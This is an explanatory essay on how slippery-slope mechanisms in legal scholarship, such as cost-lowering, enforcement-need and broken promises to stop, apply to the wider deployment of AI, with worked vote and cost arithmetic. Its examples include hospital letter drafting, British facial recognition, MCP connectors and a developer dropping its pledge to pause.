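# How One Policy Step Makes the Next More Likely: Slippery-Slope Mechanisms in Legal Scholarship and AI Deployment

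## What it means to say that one decision makes the next more likely

A slippery-slope argument is an argument against a decision that looks acceptable in itself, on the ground that it will make a later, worse decision more likely. People on every side of politics make such arguments about speech, abortion, guns, euthanasia and other issues. Many lawyers and philosophers distrust them, largely because the people making them often don't explain how the first decision would lead to the later one. Since the 1980s, a small group of legal scholars has tried to provide that explanation.

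Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, asks whether a legislator should support decision A, which she likes or at least doesn't much mind, if she fears that once A is in place other people will adopt decision B, which she strongly opposes. For example, she might support a register of gun owners but oppose a ban on guns, or support a small school-voucher programme but oppose a large one. From here on, position 0 is the status quo, A is the first step, and B is the later step that some supporters of A oppose.

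### What counts as a slope

Volokh counts as a slippery slope any situation in which one decision, A, materially raises the probability that others will bring about another, B. A may lead to B through logic or psychology, through courts or legislatures, and slowly or all at once. B also need not be more of the same thing as A, so the definition applies even where it is hard to say whether one is, as with an abortion ban that follows a rule that a woman must notify her husband. The word "others" excludes cases in which people fear their own future weakness, like the smoker who allows no cigarettes in the house.

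In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Douglas Glen Whitman define a slippery slope in terms of arguments. Their definition has three parts: an argument and decision that seem acceptable now; a "danger case", which is a later argument and decision that are clearly unacceptable; and a process by which accepting the first argument and decision makes accepting the later ones more likely. They took the term "danger case" from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who called the present decision the "instant case" in *Slippery Slopes* (1985). Like Volokh, they require only that A make B more likely, so B doesn't have to be certain or follow logically from A. But their slope can occur within one person's reasoning. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, might start from the idea that a rest is good and reason his way into idleness. They also exclude purely causal chains.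 A may change the world in ways that matter to B, but somebody must then accept an argument for B.

*Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) uses an even narrower definition, which requires the first step to commit the actor to the later ones, or at least leave him unable to oppose them rationally. It treats any argument that claims a weaker link between the steps as an ordinary argument from bad consequences. Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, finds that scholars still disagree about the definition, the form of the argument and the number of types.

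The broad definition seems right for someone deciding how to vote. Opponents of a ban will find it just as unwelcome if it passes because it has become easy to carry out as if it passes because its supporters won an argument. But if any material rise in probability counts, a listener learns almost nothing from the phrase "slippery slope" until the speaker explains how one step makes the next more likely.

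Rizzo and Whitman distinguish the slippery-slope argument, which is a prediction, from the slippery-slope event, which is the slide itself. If enough people believe the prediction, they refuse the first step and the slide never starts. A string of warnings that never came true is therefore weak evidence that the warnings were wrong, though it isn't evidence that they were right either.

### Why a clear line between A and B is not enough

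Volokh grants the point usually made against slope arguments, that A and B are different and a competent legislature can tell them apart. He argues that this doesn't answer the slope argument, because a legislator needs to know whether other citizens, judges and lawmakers are likely to draw the line where she would. He cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who observed that some distinctions are reasonable given the subject, but people will not keep to them once they try to base a policy on them.

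Much of the confusion sits in the word "we". "If we can stop now, we can stop later" holds when the same people, with the same views and the same options, vote on both days. But the legislator who likes A and hates B passes A with the help of people who want B. She is in the majority on the first day and may not be on the second. The shift need not be large. If B has 45% support before A and 51% after it, six voters in a hundred have made the difference, and the other 49 can still see the line as well as they ever did. (Whether it is reasonable to distrust later decision-makers in this way is the centre of Schauer's theory, and of the main objections to slope arguments.)

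### A world without slopes

Volokh describes a world in which the legislator could stop worrying. Voters and lawmakers there are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics, hold firm and informed opinions, and have single-peaked preferences. A preference is single-peaked when a person has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it. Because A lies between 0 and B, anyone whose favourite is 0 or B ranks A second.

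Suppose that, in a debate over putting police cameras on street lamps, 30% of voters want no cameras (0), 40% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives (A), and 30% want cameras with both (B). The move from 0 to A passes with 70%, because voters who prefer B also support it. A later move from A to B gets only 30%, because voters who prefer A now side with those who want no cameras. Voters who prefer A can safely support the first step because it doesn't make B any more popular.

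Volokh grants that this picture is often a sensible first approximation, and it probably explains why many people find slippery-slope arguments slightly paranoid. Each mechanism he describes arises when some part of the picture is wrong.

| Slope | Assumption that fails | What happens after A |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | Single-peaked preferences | B now costs less, so people who had thought the whole scheme too expensive vote for it |
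| Enforcement-need | Single-peaked preferences | People flout A, and some who doubted A back a stricter B to make it work |
| Equality | Single-peaked preferences | A favours some parties, and people who dislike unequal treatment more than they dislike B vote for B |
| Attitude-altering | Firm, informed opinions | People take the existence of A as evidence that A is right, and become readier to accept B |
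| Small-change tolerance | Unlimited time | Each step looks too small to be worth a fight |
| Political-power | The same electorate and lobbies on both days | A enlarges the group that wants B, or weakens the group that resists it |
| Political momentum | Full information about rivals' strength | Legislators infer from the victory on A that its backers are hard to beat |

The cost-lowering, enforcement-need and equality slopes all occur because some people have multi-peaked preferences, meaning that they prefer either extreme to the middle option, A. The political-power slope fits the scheme badly. Even if everyone is rational and informed and has single-peaked preferences, the slide can still happen because A has changed who votes or lobbies. For that row, the table adds the assumption of a constant electorate, which Volokh doesn't list even though his stylised world depends on it.

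### From gun registration to gun confiscation

Volokh applies the catalogue to a familiar American claim, that gun registration (A) will lead to gun confiscation (B). He finds six ways this might happen.

- People come to see gun ownership as a privilege that the government grants and may therefore withdraw.
- People ignore registration as too small to bother about, and a run of such small changes adds up to confiscation or something close to it.
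- The victory makes the gun-control movement look strong, and legislators become easier to persuade.
- The burden of registering puts some people off buying guns, so gun owners become a smaller share of the public and lose voting power.
- The register tells the police which houses to search, which makes confiscation cheaper.
- The register makes the searches lawful. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a search of every house for guns, but an entry in the register may give a magistrate "probable cause" to issue a warrant for one house.

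Volokh finds only two of the routes from gun registration to confiscation fairly plausible, that registration makes searches cheaper and that it makes warrants easier to get. Neither requires anybody to change their mind about whether confiscation is right. Another reader might rate the voting-power route higher, but considering each route separately is more useful than Volokh's ranking of them. Someone who asks in general terms whether registration "leads to" confiscation will probably picture a public slowly growing numb to gun laws, find that far-fetched, and drop the subject without considering that registration gives the government a list of gun owners' addresses.

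Some historical cases also suggest this. England, New York City and Australia each confiscated at least some kinds of gun after introducing gun registration. Volokh quotes a 1997 press report from Canberra that the firearms registry had begun tracking down 174 registered weapons that had become illegal and were still missing. A register therefore does help to enforce confiscation, but Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure whether legislators would have held back from confiscation without one.

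Registration may also make confiscation less likely. It might rouse gun-rights groups to fight harder, or prove so useless or intrusive that supporters of gun control lose faith in it. The odds of confiscation can also change for reasons unrelated to registration. When Volokh later serialised the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Slippery Slope June*, he added that the Supreme Court had since held gun confiscation unconstitutional in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). The vote was five to four, a later court might overrule the decision, and it may still allow the government to confiscate particular kinds of weapon. Even so, anyone considering registration after the ruling had less reason to fear confiscation than in 2003.

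### Putting numbers on the choice

The legislator's problem breaks down, in Volokh's account, into how much she likes A, how much she dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead others to B. He attaches no figures, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose that A is worth 10 to her, that B would cost her 200, and that A would raise the chance of B from 10% to 20%. The extra ten percentage points cost her 0.10 × 200 = 20 in expectation. That is twice what A is worth, so she should oppose it. In general she should support A when

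value of A > (chance of B with A − chance of B without A) × cost of B.

With these figures, she breaks even if A raises the chance of B by five percentage points. If A raised it by only one point, the expected loss would be 2 against a gain of 10, and refusing A would be a mistake.

It is easy to miscalculate how much A raises the chance of B. An opponent of A may attribute the whole 20% risk to it, for an expected loss of 40, although half of that risk already existed and will remain if A fails. A subtler mistake is to assume that blocking A leaves the chance of B where it is today. Volokh notes that a refusal can itself lead to B, for instance if voters lose patience with the people who blocked a modest reform. If refusing A would raise the chance of B to 15%, A adds only five points, the expected loss falls to 10, and the legislator has no reason to prefer either vote.

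Rizzo and Whitman describe the same weighing of good against bad as the simplest response to a persuasive slippery-slope argument. But they think few people will find it satisfying, because a decision-maker wants A together with a rule that prevents B.

People seem to consider probability when they judge slippery-slope arguments. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, take up an earlier proposal by two of them that Bayesian decision theory, which weighs outcomes by their probability and value, can separate strong slope arguments from weak ones. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, report that endorsement in these experiments depended on how probable an argument's steps seemed and on how far the first action and the final consequence fell into the same category. Other work found that listeners also respond to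 who is speaking, but Anderson et al. count only a few lines of empirical research in all. These findings concern how people rate arguments. They don't show how often a first step raises the chance of a second, or by how much, and the legislator's answer depends on that.

### Access, autonomy and integration

AI deployment can widen in three ways, through access, autonomy and integration. Access is who and what can reach a system, such as customers, staff and databases. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person signing off. Integration is how much other systems depend on it. An approval step is any decision by a government, court or company that widens what an AI system may do or who may use it.

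Suppose A is a hospital's decision to let an AI system draft discharge letters, each of which a doctor reads and signs. B could increase the system's autonomy, by sending the letters out unsigned, or widen access to it, by opening it to patients at home. B could also deepen the system's integration, if the pharmacy rebuilt its ordering software around the drafts so that nobody could switch the system off without stopping the supply of medicines. A doctor might welcome A and fear only one of these later steps. The notation also covers rules that restrict AI, where A might be a duty to report accidents and B a licence that small developers could not afford.

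The test for each mechanism, in either setting, is to ask who decides on B, what A changed for those people (their costs, information, legal powers or number), and whether B would have happened without A.

Gun registration gives later legislators a way to search for guns that is cheaper and more likely to be lawful. It is harder to establish what they would have done without it. Volokh says that he wanted to include case studies but gave up the idea because it is generally so hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. He prints two press cuttings that show the difficulty. In 1993 the vice chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that there was any slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and said the commission's overriding concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all public places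 of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The sequence fits a slippery slope, but smoking bans were spreading elsewhere too, and Princeton might have adopted one even if it had never acted on cigarette machines. Volokh also warns against the opposite error. Once the later step is law, people easily assume that powerful social forces had made it inevitable, when an earlier step may have led to it.

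The counterfactual is even harder to establish with AI because the technology keeps changing between decisions. If the hospital's system makes fewer mistakes each month, the managers may stop requiring a doctor's signature for that reason alone, and might have done so even if they had never used the system with signatures. To call the sequence a slippery slope, one has to identify a change caused by using the system with signatures, such as a pharmacy that now relies on the drafts or junior doctors who have never written a discharge letter.

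## Why the argument rests on distrust of later decision-makers

Anyone who makes a slippery-slope argument concedes that the decision at hand, A, is tolerable, and objects that it will lead to a worse one, B. If B is a mistake and people can tell it from A, the danger must come from whoever later chooses B. Frederick Schauer developed this account in *Slippery Slopes*, and both defenders and critics of slope arguments have built on it.

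Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* sets out Schauer's conditions. They resemble Rizzo and Whitman's definition but add that it must be possible to describe the instant case and the danger case in different words. Otherwise, anyone who accepted the first case would already have accepted the second, and there would be nothing left to predict.

### Complaints that resemble slope arguments

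Schauer wanted to separate slope arguments from other objections that also mention bad cases. The simplest of these is that the instant case is itself bad. For example, we can explain why the state shouldn't censor *Hamlet* without a slope argument.

Another objection is that a rule is too broad. Suppose the government bans publishing plans for a hydrogen bomb because they could endanger the public. That reason already covers much other material that the First Amendment plainly protects. The rule is too broad from the day the government adopts it, even if every later judge is wise.

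A critic may also object that a decision gives somebody too much authority. Schauer's example is an appeal court that rules that six jurors are enough for a criminal trial. The critic may accept six jurors and not worry that the number will later fall to five, but still deny that courts should choose the number at all.

All three objections could come up at the hospital whose AI system drafts discharge letters for doctors to sign. A doctor might think the drafts are too poor to use. If the managers approved them because the system writes as accurately as a junior doctor, a critic could reply that the same reason would justify using it for prescriptions. Someone might also object on grounds of authority that the software department made a decision that belonged to the medical staff. Someone making a slope argument accepts the signed letters, the reason for them and the people who approved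 them, but predicts that somebody will later stop requiring the signature.

Mayo doubts that these distinctions hold outside the courts. People who deny a court's authority over jury size probably do so because they fear what it will do with that authority later, which makes theirs a slope argument too. Breadth is also hard to judge outside the courts, because most people don't publish their reasons. A grandparent who gives one grandchild an unusually expensive present may have created an obligation to the others or merely raised their hopes, and Mayo thinks working out which would be a waste of time. Much the same difficulty arises when a company widens access to an AI system without publishing its reasons.

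Even a published reason may not settle how far a decision reaches. In his series at Reason, Volokh imagines that the Supreme Court upholds campus bans on racial, sexual and religious slurs because, all things considered, their benefits outweigh their costs. This test is so vague that later judges could conclude that it also justifies a ban on reasoned arguments about biological differences between the sexes, though supporters of the decision may say it doesn't. Whether the Court's reason is too broad therefore depends on how later judges will read it.

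### What later decision-makers might do

Schauer attributes the risk to limited understanding, bias and imprecise language. A later judge may not grasp why an earlier one drew a line, may want a result that the line forbids, or may find that its wording allows a broader reading. Mayo states explicitly that the argument presumes later decision-makers may decide the danger case in a way that today's would think unwise, since otherwise there would be no risk. He describes this as a gradual "corruption" of a principle, a value or the capacity to make decisions.

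"Corruption" is too strong a word for some of these cases, because the distrust the argument needs can be no more than an expectation that other people will disagree. Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, imagines two judges, Anna and Bob, who treat each other's rulings as precedent. Anna decides for A on a principle that she reads as supporting A but not B. Bob thinks the principle is wrong and would have kept the status quo, but he follows her precedent. He reads the principle as supporting B as well, so he decides for B in the next case. The result was neither judge's first choice. Bob isn't biased or careless, and Anna could have predicted the result if she had known how he read the principle.

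It can still sound insulting. That may partly explain why slope arguments rarely persuade anyone who doesn't already agree, which puzzles Mayo because the people who make them treat them as central reasons for their position. A listener who trusts the later judges will see no danger, and hearing that A resembles B won't change that.

Evidence about those judges could change the listener's mind. The Incidental Economist quotes the law professor Andrew Koppelman on the constitutional challenges to American health reform. Koppelman credits Schauer with showing that every slippery-slope argument depends on a prediction, and says that people go wrong by treating an empirical claim as a logical one. Schauer also noticed that an opponent can often claim a slope running in the opposite direction, which makes evidence even more necessary.

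Sometimes the evidence will favour trusting later decision-makers. Lister takes from Schauer the point that although a minimum of six jurors is somewhat arbitrary, since five would be nearly as good, this alone gives no reason to expect slippage. Everyone can see where the line is, and if they also agree that there has to be one, they have little reason to move it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, another critic, Rick Hills, makes the broader claim that the slope in court rulings on sexual privacy has plenty of "conceptual ledges", natural places to stop for anyone who bothers to look for a theory. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether the next judge will look for a theory or want to stop at one of those ledges. Hugh LaFollette similarly argues in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that even a complete answer to the logical version of the argument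 would leave open whether people will slide for psychological, social or political reasons.

### Three objections from rational choice

Rizzo and Whitman take up three objections that would each make slope arguments look irrational. The first, which they call the automaton objection, is that people can refuse the later step, B, when it comes up if it is bad, and that assuming otherwise treats them as machines. The legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg similarly argues that if we can stop now, we can stop later.

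Rizzo and Whitman grant that later decision-makers will be free to refuse. But the first step can make refusing harder. Once the public pays for everybody's medical care, one person's unhealthy habits cost other people money, which gives voters a new reason to regulate those habits. Accepting one argument can also make a related one easier to accept. Their main reply, though, is the one Volokh gives van der Burg, that different people may be making the later decisions.

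This last reply works well for a legislature, where an election can replace the majority between A and B. But if the same five people on a hospital board will vote on both, Van der Burg's claim is much stronger, and anyone who still fears B has to explain how A would change the board's costs or beliefs.

According to the imputation objection, if A really does lead to B, then the harm of B counts against A, and A shouldn't have looked attractive to begin with. Rizzo and Whitman reply that this concedes the slope argument, whose purpose is to get people to consider a harm they usually overlook. They add that the harm may not fall on the person deciding. A judge who releases a well-meaning but thoughtless person from a contract gets the satisfaction of being kind, while everyone shares the damage to the security of contracts.

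The second reply is more troubling because it doesn't depend on anybody being short-sighted. The judge may foresee the whole slide and release the person anyway. A warning can help a legislator who has forgotten about B, but it will have little effect on a hospital manager who gets the savings from unsigned letters this year and expects to have changed jobs before anything goes wrong.

Rizzo and Whitman's third objection, presentism, is the hardest of the three to answer. Whoever adopts B will presumably think it right at the time, so anyone making the slippery-slope argument has to explain why today's judgment should count for more than theirs.

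A decision can be right in its circumstances even if the circumstances are regrettable. If the hospital uses AI drafts for so long that none of its junior doctors can write a discharge letter, and it then runs short of senior doctors to check the drafts, sending the letters unsigned may be the best choice left. A doctor could oppose the drafts to keep later managers out of that position, without claiming that those managers will have bad judgement or bad values.

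Sometimes, however, A would change the values themselves. Rizzo and Whitman say that people can still judge between possible futures by higher-order values, and may try to bind their successors, as judges do when they set precedents. They admit to presentism in the sense that anyone making a decision has to use the values she holds now. That seems right, but it doesn't settle when she should try to prevent a successor's change of mind. Lister points out that people can learn valuable lessons from a new policy, and that refusing A for fear that they will learn the wrong lesson also keeps them from learning the right one. For example, managers who have watched the drafts for five years know things the doctor didn't know when she objected.

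Later managers may change their minds because mistakes have fallen, which is evidence about whether unsigned letters are safe. They may also do so because a contract is expensive to cancel, which would push them towards unsigned letters even if the letters were dangerous. Both may happen at once, and managers who want the savings will naturally talk about the fall in mistakes.

### Whether slope reasoning undermines itself

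In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), David Enoch applies the same distrust to the people who make slippery-slope arguments. He says these arguments rely on our imperfect ability to draw distinctions and stick to them. But to use them well, we have to tell which distinctions people can stick to and which they can't. We will be imperfect at that too, so we will fail to separate good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones. There is therefore a slippery-slope argument for never using slippery-slope arguments.

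Enoch's argument is a problem for people who already accept slippery-slope reasoning, even though it is the kind of argument he wants to ban. He can ask them why they make an exception for this instance of it.

The weaker step is the inference that people who judge slope arguments imperfectly would be better off without them. Suppose a legislator hears 100 slope arguments over her career, of which 30 are sound. She accepts 24 of the sound ones, each of which saves her from a loss of 10, and 14 of the 70 unsound ones, each of which leads her to give up a reform worth 5. She comes out ahead by 240 − 70 = 170, compared with ignoring all 100. If she accepted 56 of the unsound ones, she would lose 280 to gain 240, and would do better under Enoch's ban. She breaks even if she accepts 48 unsound ones.

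Nobody has real figures of this kind. Mayo thinks people often judge slope arguments confidently and correctly, taking warnings about cocaine seriously and dismissing warnings about dancing or playing cards. But those are easy cases. Schauer himself accepts that many slope claims are exaggerated, which suggests that people fall for a fair number of bad arguments.

Enoch's argument also applies to fewer slippery slopes than it seems to. A legislator can predict that a gun register will make searches easier without assuming that anyone is bad at making distinctions. The argument applies best to slopes in which people lose track of a distinction, which are also the slopes where a speaker is most likely to be guessing.

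Lister draws a more moderate conclusion, a presumption against deciding on the basis of slippery-slope arguments. A speaker must meet fairly stringent conditions to overcome it, including having good reason to believe that the slope can't be eliminated. Someone who feared unsigned letters would first have to consider whether the hospital could keep the drafts and protect the signature.

### Promises to stop later

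Supporters of A often try to prevent B by promising to stop if things go badly, but the value of that promise depends on whether later decision-makers will keep it. Consider again the legislator for whom A was worth 10 but carried an expected loss of 20, because it raised the chance of B by ten percentage points. Suppose that the promise, if kept, would cut the increase to two points. The expected loss would fall to 4, and she should support A. But if she thinks there is only an even chance that the promise will be kept, the increase averages six points and the expected loss is 12, so she should still oppose A. To support it, she needs to be at least 62.5% confident that later decision-makers will keep the promise.

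Later decision-makers can abandon a rule without openly breaking it. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a student who wants a make-up exam that the teacher's rule forbids. He can ask for an exception to the rule, or argue that the rule itself should include an exception for cases like his. If the same person writes and applies the rule, the second request may succeed where the first would have failed.

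AI developers are in this position when they write their own frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that tie dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

Suppose somebody accepted the development of more capable models (A) because of the pledge, but feared that the company would one day continue without adequate safeguards (B). The change gives them a reason to rely less on such pledges, whatever the motive for it, but it doesn't show that the later decision-makers were untrustworthy. If the company learned that a pause would leave the world no safer, perhaps because its rivals would continue anyway, even the people who first asked for the pledge might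 agree to drop it. If a pause had instead become too expensive because the company had gained investors and customers while the pledge was in force, then the earlier steps would have made B harder to refuse, as Rizzo and Whitman describe. The two explanations can overlap, since the company's own releases may be part of the reason its rivals continue.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell a reasonable update from a convenient one when the company that a pause would hurt also decides whether its pledge to pause still makes sense. The pledge would deserve more confidence if the company couldn't change it without the consent of someone with no stake in avoiding a pause, but a mistaken pledge would then be harder to correct.

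## When a first step makes the next one cheaper

Later decision-makers can adopt B simply because A has made it cheaper, without breaking a promise or overlooking a distinction. Volokh's main example is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps, where A is the cameras alone and B adds face recognition and a permanent archive. People who want A but not B have nothing to fear from the plan if every voter has single-peaked preferences, but they do if some voters object to B's price, because those voters may accept B once the cameras are in place.

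### How the camera votes turn out

Suppose first that cameras cost nothing. In Volokh's figures, 20% of voters would still want none, because they don't want the police filming the street. Another 20% would want A but not B. The remaining 60% would want B, but would take A if they couldn't get B.

But 30% of the people who want A, and 30% of those who want B, think cameras of either kind are too expensive. That leaves 14% (20% × 0.7) who are willing to pay for A but don't want B, and 42% (60% × 0.7) who are willing to pay for B.

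A proposal to go straight to B, cameras with face recognition and an archive, gets 42% and fails. A proposal for A, cameras alone, gets that 42% plus another 14%, for a total of 56%. Volokh assumes that changing the law takes about 55%, because a bill usually has to get through two houses and past an executive, so A just passes. The government buys thousands of cameras, wires them up and protects them from vandals. A few years later, somebody proposes adding face recognition and an archive at no extra cost. Everyone who liked B in principle can now vote for it, and it passes with 60%.

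| Voters | Share | Ranking at the start | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras, or want only A and find it too expensive | 26% | 0, A, B | No | No | No |
| Like B but find cameras too expensive | 18% | 0, B, A | No | Yes | No |
| Want A and will pay for it | 14% | A, 0, B | Yes | No | No |
| Want B and will pay for it | 42% | B, A, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | | 56% | 60% | 42% |

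The 18% who like B but find cameras too expensive decide the outcome. They would rather have no cameras, but if the government is going to buy them anyway, they want as much surveillance as possible for the money. A is therefore their last choice, which makes their preferences multi-peaked. After A passes despite their opposition, their votes allow B to pass, even though their views on police surveillance haven't changed.

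The moderates, the 14% who want A and will pay for it, do worst, because their votes carried A and they end up with B, which they like least. If they had voted against A, it would have got only 42%, and they would have kept their second choice, no cameras. They can get their first choice, A without B, only if something else blocks B. A constitutional limit might block it, or the government could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition software.

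Voters can't easily undo the result either. Before the government bought any cameras, 58% of them preferred no cameras to B. So majorities preferred A to 0, B to A, and 0 to B, which could have kept voters moving from 0 to A to B and back to 0. But the 18% wanted 0 only to save money, and taking the cameras down won't recover it. Without their support, a proposal to return to 0 gets 40%.

Volokh calls the example highly stylised, and it works only if between about 8% and 31% of the people who like A or B object to the cost. Below that range, B would pass at the first vote and A would make no difference. Above it, A would fail. B also has to be nearly free once A is in place. Voters making up 18 percentage points switch to supporting B, and B needs 13 of those points to pass. If software and storage were still too expensive for six points' worth of these voters, B would get 54% and fail.

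### Information, tools, experience and legal power

A may supply a tool, such as cameras. Volokh also lists information, experience and legal power. The gun register supplied information and legal power.

A government can learn from its early mistakes. Suppose it runs a small school-voucher programme for several years and gradually fixes what goes wrong. Voters who liked the idea of a large programme but expected the government to run it badly may now support one. As with the cameras, someone who opposes a large programme in principle therefore has a reason not to want the government to become good at running a small one.

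Experience can also make B less likely, because a trial may show that B works badly. A camera network, by contrast, makes face recognition cheaper whatever anyone thinks of the results. A successful trial is a good reason to drop the objection that B might fail, but not objections to what B would do when it worked.

### Face recognition in Britain

British councils now have cameras much like the ones in the example. The AI cameras they buy often have face recognition built in, and each council chooses which functions to turn on. According to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026), North Tyneside has turned it on in 193 cameras and Preston in 130. North Tyneside checks faces on all of its cameras against watchlists, and it adds people to those lists when the police ask. Preston says it has a watchlist on only one camera, inside a council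 building.

Once a council owns such cameras, moving from A to B probably costs little more than changing a setting and drawing up a watchlist. But some councils have bought the cameras and left face recognition off, so low cost alone isn't enough to make a council take that step. There is also no sign that voters once thought face recognition too expensive and then changed their minds. Neither North Tyneside nor Preston consulted the public before introducing it, so if anyone's view of the cost mattered, it was that of councillors and officials.

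London's Metropolitan Police used to run live face recognition, which scans people as they walk past, from specialist vans. It now plans to mount cameras on lampposts and other existing street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) describes the six-month pilot in Croydon that came first. The police reported more than 470,000 people passing the cameras, over 170 arrests and only one false alert. The city already had the lampposts, and the pilot gave the police experience. The police cite the results in support of the expansion, but we can't tell from that whether they would have gone ahead without them.

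Smaller police forces can borrow face recognition equipment that larger ones have already bought. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Suffolk's police planned deployments for November 2026 with a van and software on loan from Bedfordshire. In three operations that August, Suffolk had scanned 82,590 faces and made four arrests, two of them during a deployment in which the system produced no alerts. A force that had to buy its own van might have asked whether those results justified the expense. In Essex, by contrast, experience with live face recognition led the police to pause it in March 2026 over accuracy and bias. They later revised their procedures and said they were confident they could resume.

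Police also search for faces in images they already have. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) puts these searches at more than 25,000 a month. Officers compare the images with a national database of custody photographs, a good example of information that makes a later use cheap. But the images come from phones, dashcams, video doorbells and social media as well as CCTV, so police would have plenty of faces to search for even if councils had never installed street cameras.

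The Home Office puts more weight on law than on price. It said in December 2025 that the patchwork of existing law didn't give police the confidence to use face recognition on a much larger scale, according to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026). In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy, which removed some of the legal doubt. The government has also promised a legal framework with an independent regulator. Campaigners have asked for legislation to restrain the police, but the Home Office expects new laws to help all forces use the technology "with greater confidence and more often". A law that limits face recognition can therefore also make wider use easier by giving police the legal power for it.

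Face recognition still cost a lot, even in a country full of cameras. The Home Office's plans of January 2026 included £26 million for a national face-recognition system and £11.6 million for live face recognition. In February Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, called on the Metropolitan Police to publish the full financial and operational costs of its deployments. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much the existing equipment saved. There is fairly good evidence that earlier steps in Britain supplied tools, experience and legal cover, but much less that anyone had opposed face recognition because of its price and then changed sides.

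### Connecting AI models to other software

A company that wants an AI model to use its calendar, customer records or payment system has to connect the model to them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024, gives developers a common way to do this. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers a data source or tool in a standard form, and any AI application that supports the protocol can then use it.

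Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* claimed that every new data source had needed its own custom implementation, which made connected systems hard to expand. If developers wrote separate code to connect each of five AI applications to each of 20 data sources, they would need 100 connectors. With a shared standard, they would build 20 servers and add support for the protocol to five applications, or 25 pieces of work. A sixth application would then take one more piece of work instead of 20.

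Anthropic had an interest in describing the problem this way, but VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases Model Context Protocol to standardize AI data integration* also reported that developers had to write code whenever they connected a model to a new source. Tina Schuchman, a Microsoft executive, later credited the protocol with letting the company's Foundry platform grow from dozens of integrations to thousands. Her statement is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, but it is an endorsement that the protocol's maintainers published on their blog to promote a new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

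Suppose a company lets an AI system read its documents (A) and later considers letting it edit them and send emails (B). For A, the company pays for a server, a way for the system to log in and perhaps a security review. B may then need only a change in permissions, because a single server often contains tools for both reading and acting. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports that 11,174 of 19,388 public MCP servers (58%) had tools that could change something outside the model. A company that installs one of these 11,174 servers to look things up may also acquire the tools for B, as a council does when it buys a camera with built-in face recognition.

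The use of such tools has grown. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, counted about 4,900 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act rose from 27% of downloads to 65%. But most of this shift came from general-purpose tools that let a model control a browser or a whole computer. It doesn't seem to come from companies that bought a connector for reading and later allowed it to write.

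Downloads are also a rough guide to use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. The figures count installations, not later use, and may mostly reflect developers trying things out. They also leave out ready-made connectors inside chatbots. Software-related servers made up 90% of downloads, so we can learn little from the figures about hospitals or banks.

Getting permission takes up more of the remaining work than writing code. The maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol blog that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which means establishing what a system may access and on whose behalf. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how to handle authorization once for a whole organisation. An administrator approves a connector, and employees in the relevant groups find it already connected when they first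 log in. If A is access for ten people in the finance department, extending it to 500 other employees (B) now takes very little work. Those 500 people also never have to decide whether they want the connection, which someone who was happy with A might regard as a loss.

There are good reasons to doubt that the cost of connection was the main obstacle. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) tested six commercial models with MCP tools and found that access to the tools reduced their accuracy by 9.5% on average, so some companies may have stayed away because the connected systems worked badly. The study predates the current models, which may well use tools better. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners, found that they achieved reliability mainly through the design of the whole system. Stein cites its finding that 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps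 before a person intervened. A company that restricts its agents because it doesn't trust them won't give them more autonomy just because the connectors are cheap.

AI has also made connectors cheaper to write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. A company that had never connected anything would have benefited from this too, and from the standard itself. Publishing and adopting the standard was a first step that made later ones cheaper for the developers involved. But a hospital deciding in 2026 whether to connect its first system will have the standard available even if it refuses. Its first connection lowers the cost of the next step only by reducing what the hospital itself would have to pay for, such as its security review and login arrangements.

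### Government AI platforms

Governments can share that kind of spending across departments. In the United States, FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security reviews, lets agencies reuse a review instead of repeating it. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, opened USAi, a platform that offers agencies AI models from several companies. Once a platform like this has security approval, a contract and a login system, adding another model or use should cost much less than starting from nothing.

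Suppose a department spends $500,000 on the approval, contract and login system for an AI platform, and each use costs another $20,000 to set up. It builds the platform so that staff can draft letters, and later considers using it to screen benefit claims for fraud, which would save $300,000. Screening would have lost the department $220,000 if it had to build the platform first, but with the platform already in place, it costs only $20,000 and saves a net $280,000. A civil servant who supported the letters but opposed the screening would have helped make the screening financially worthwhile.

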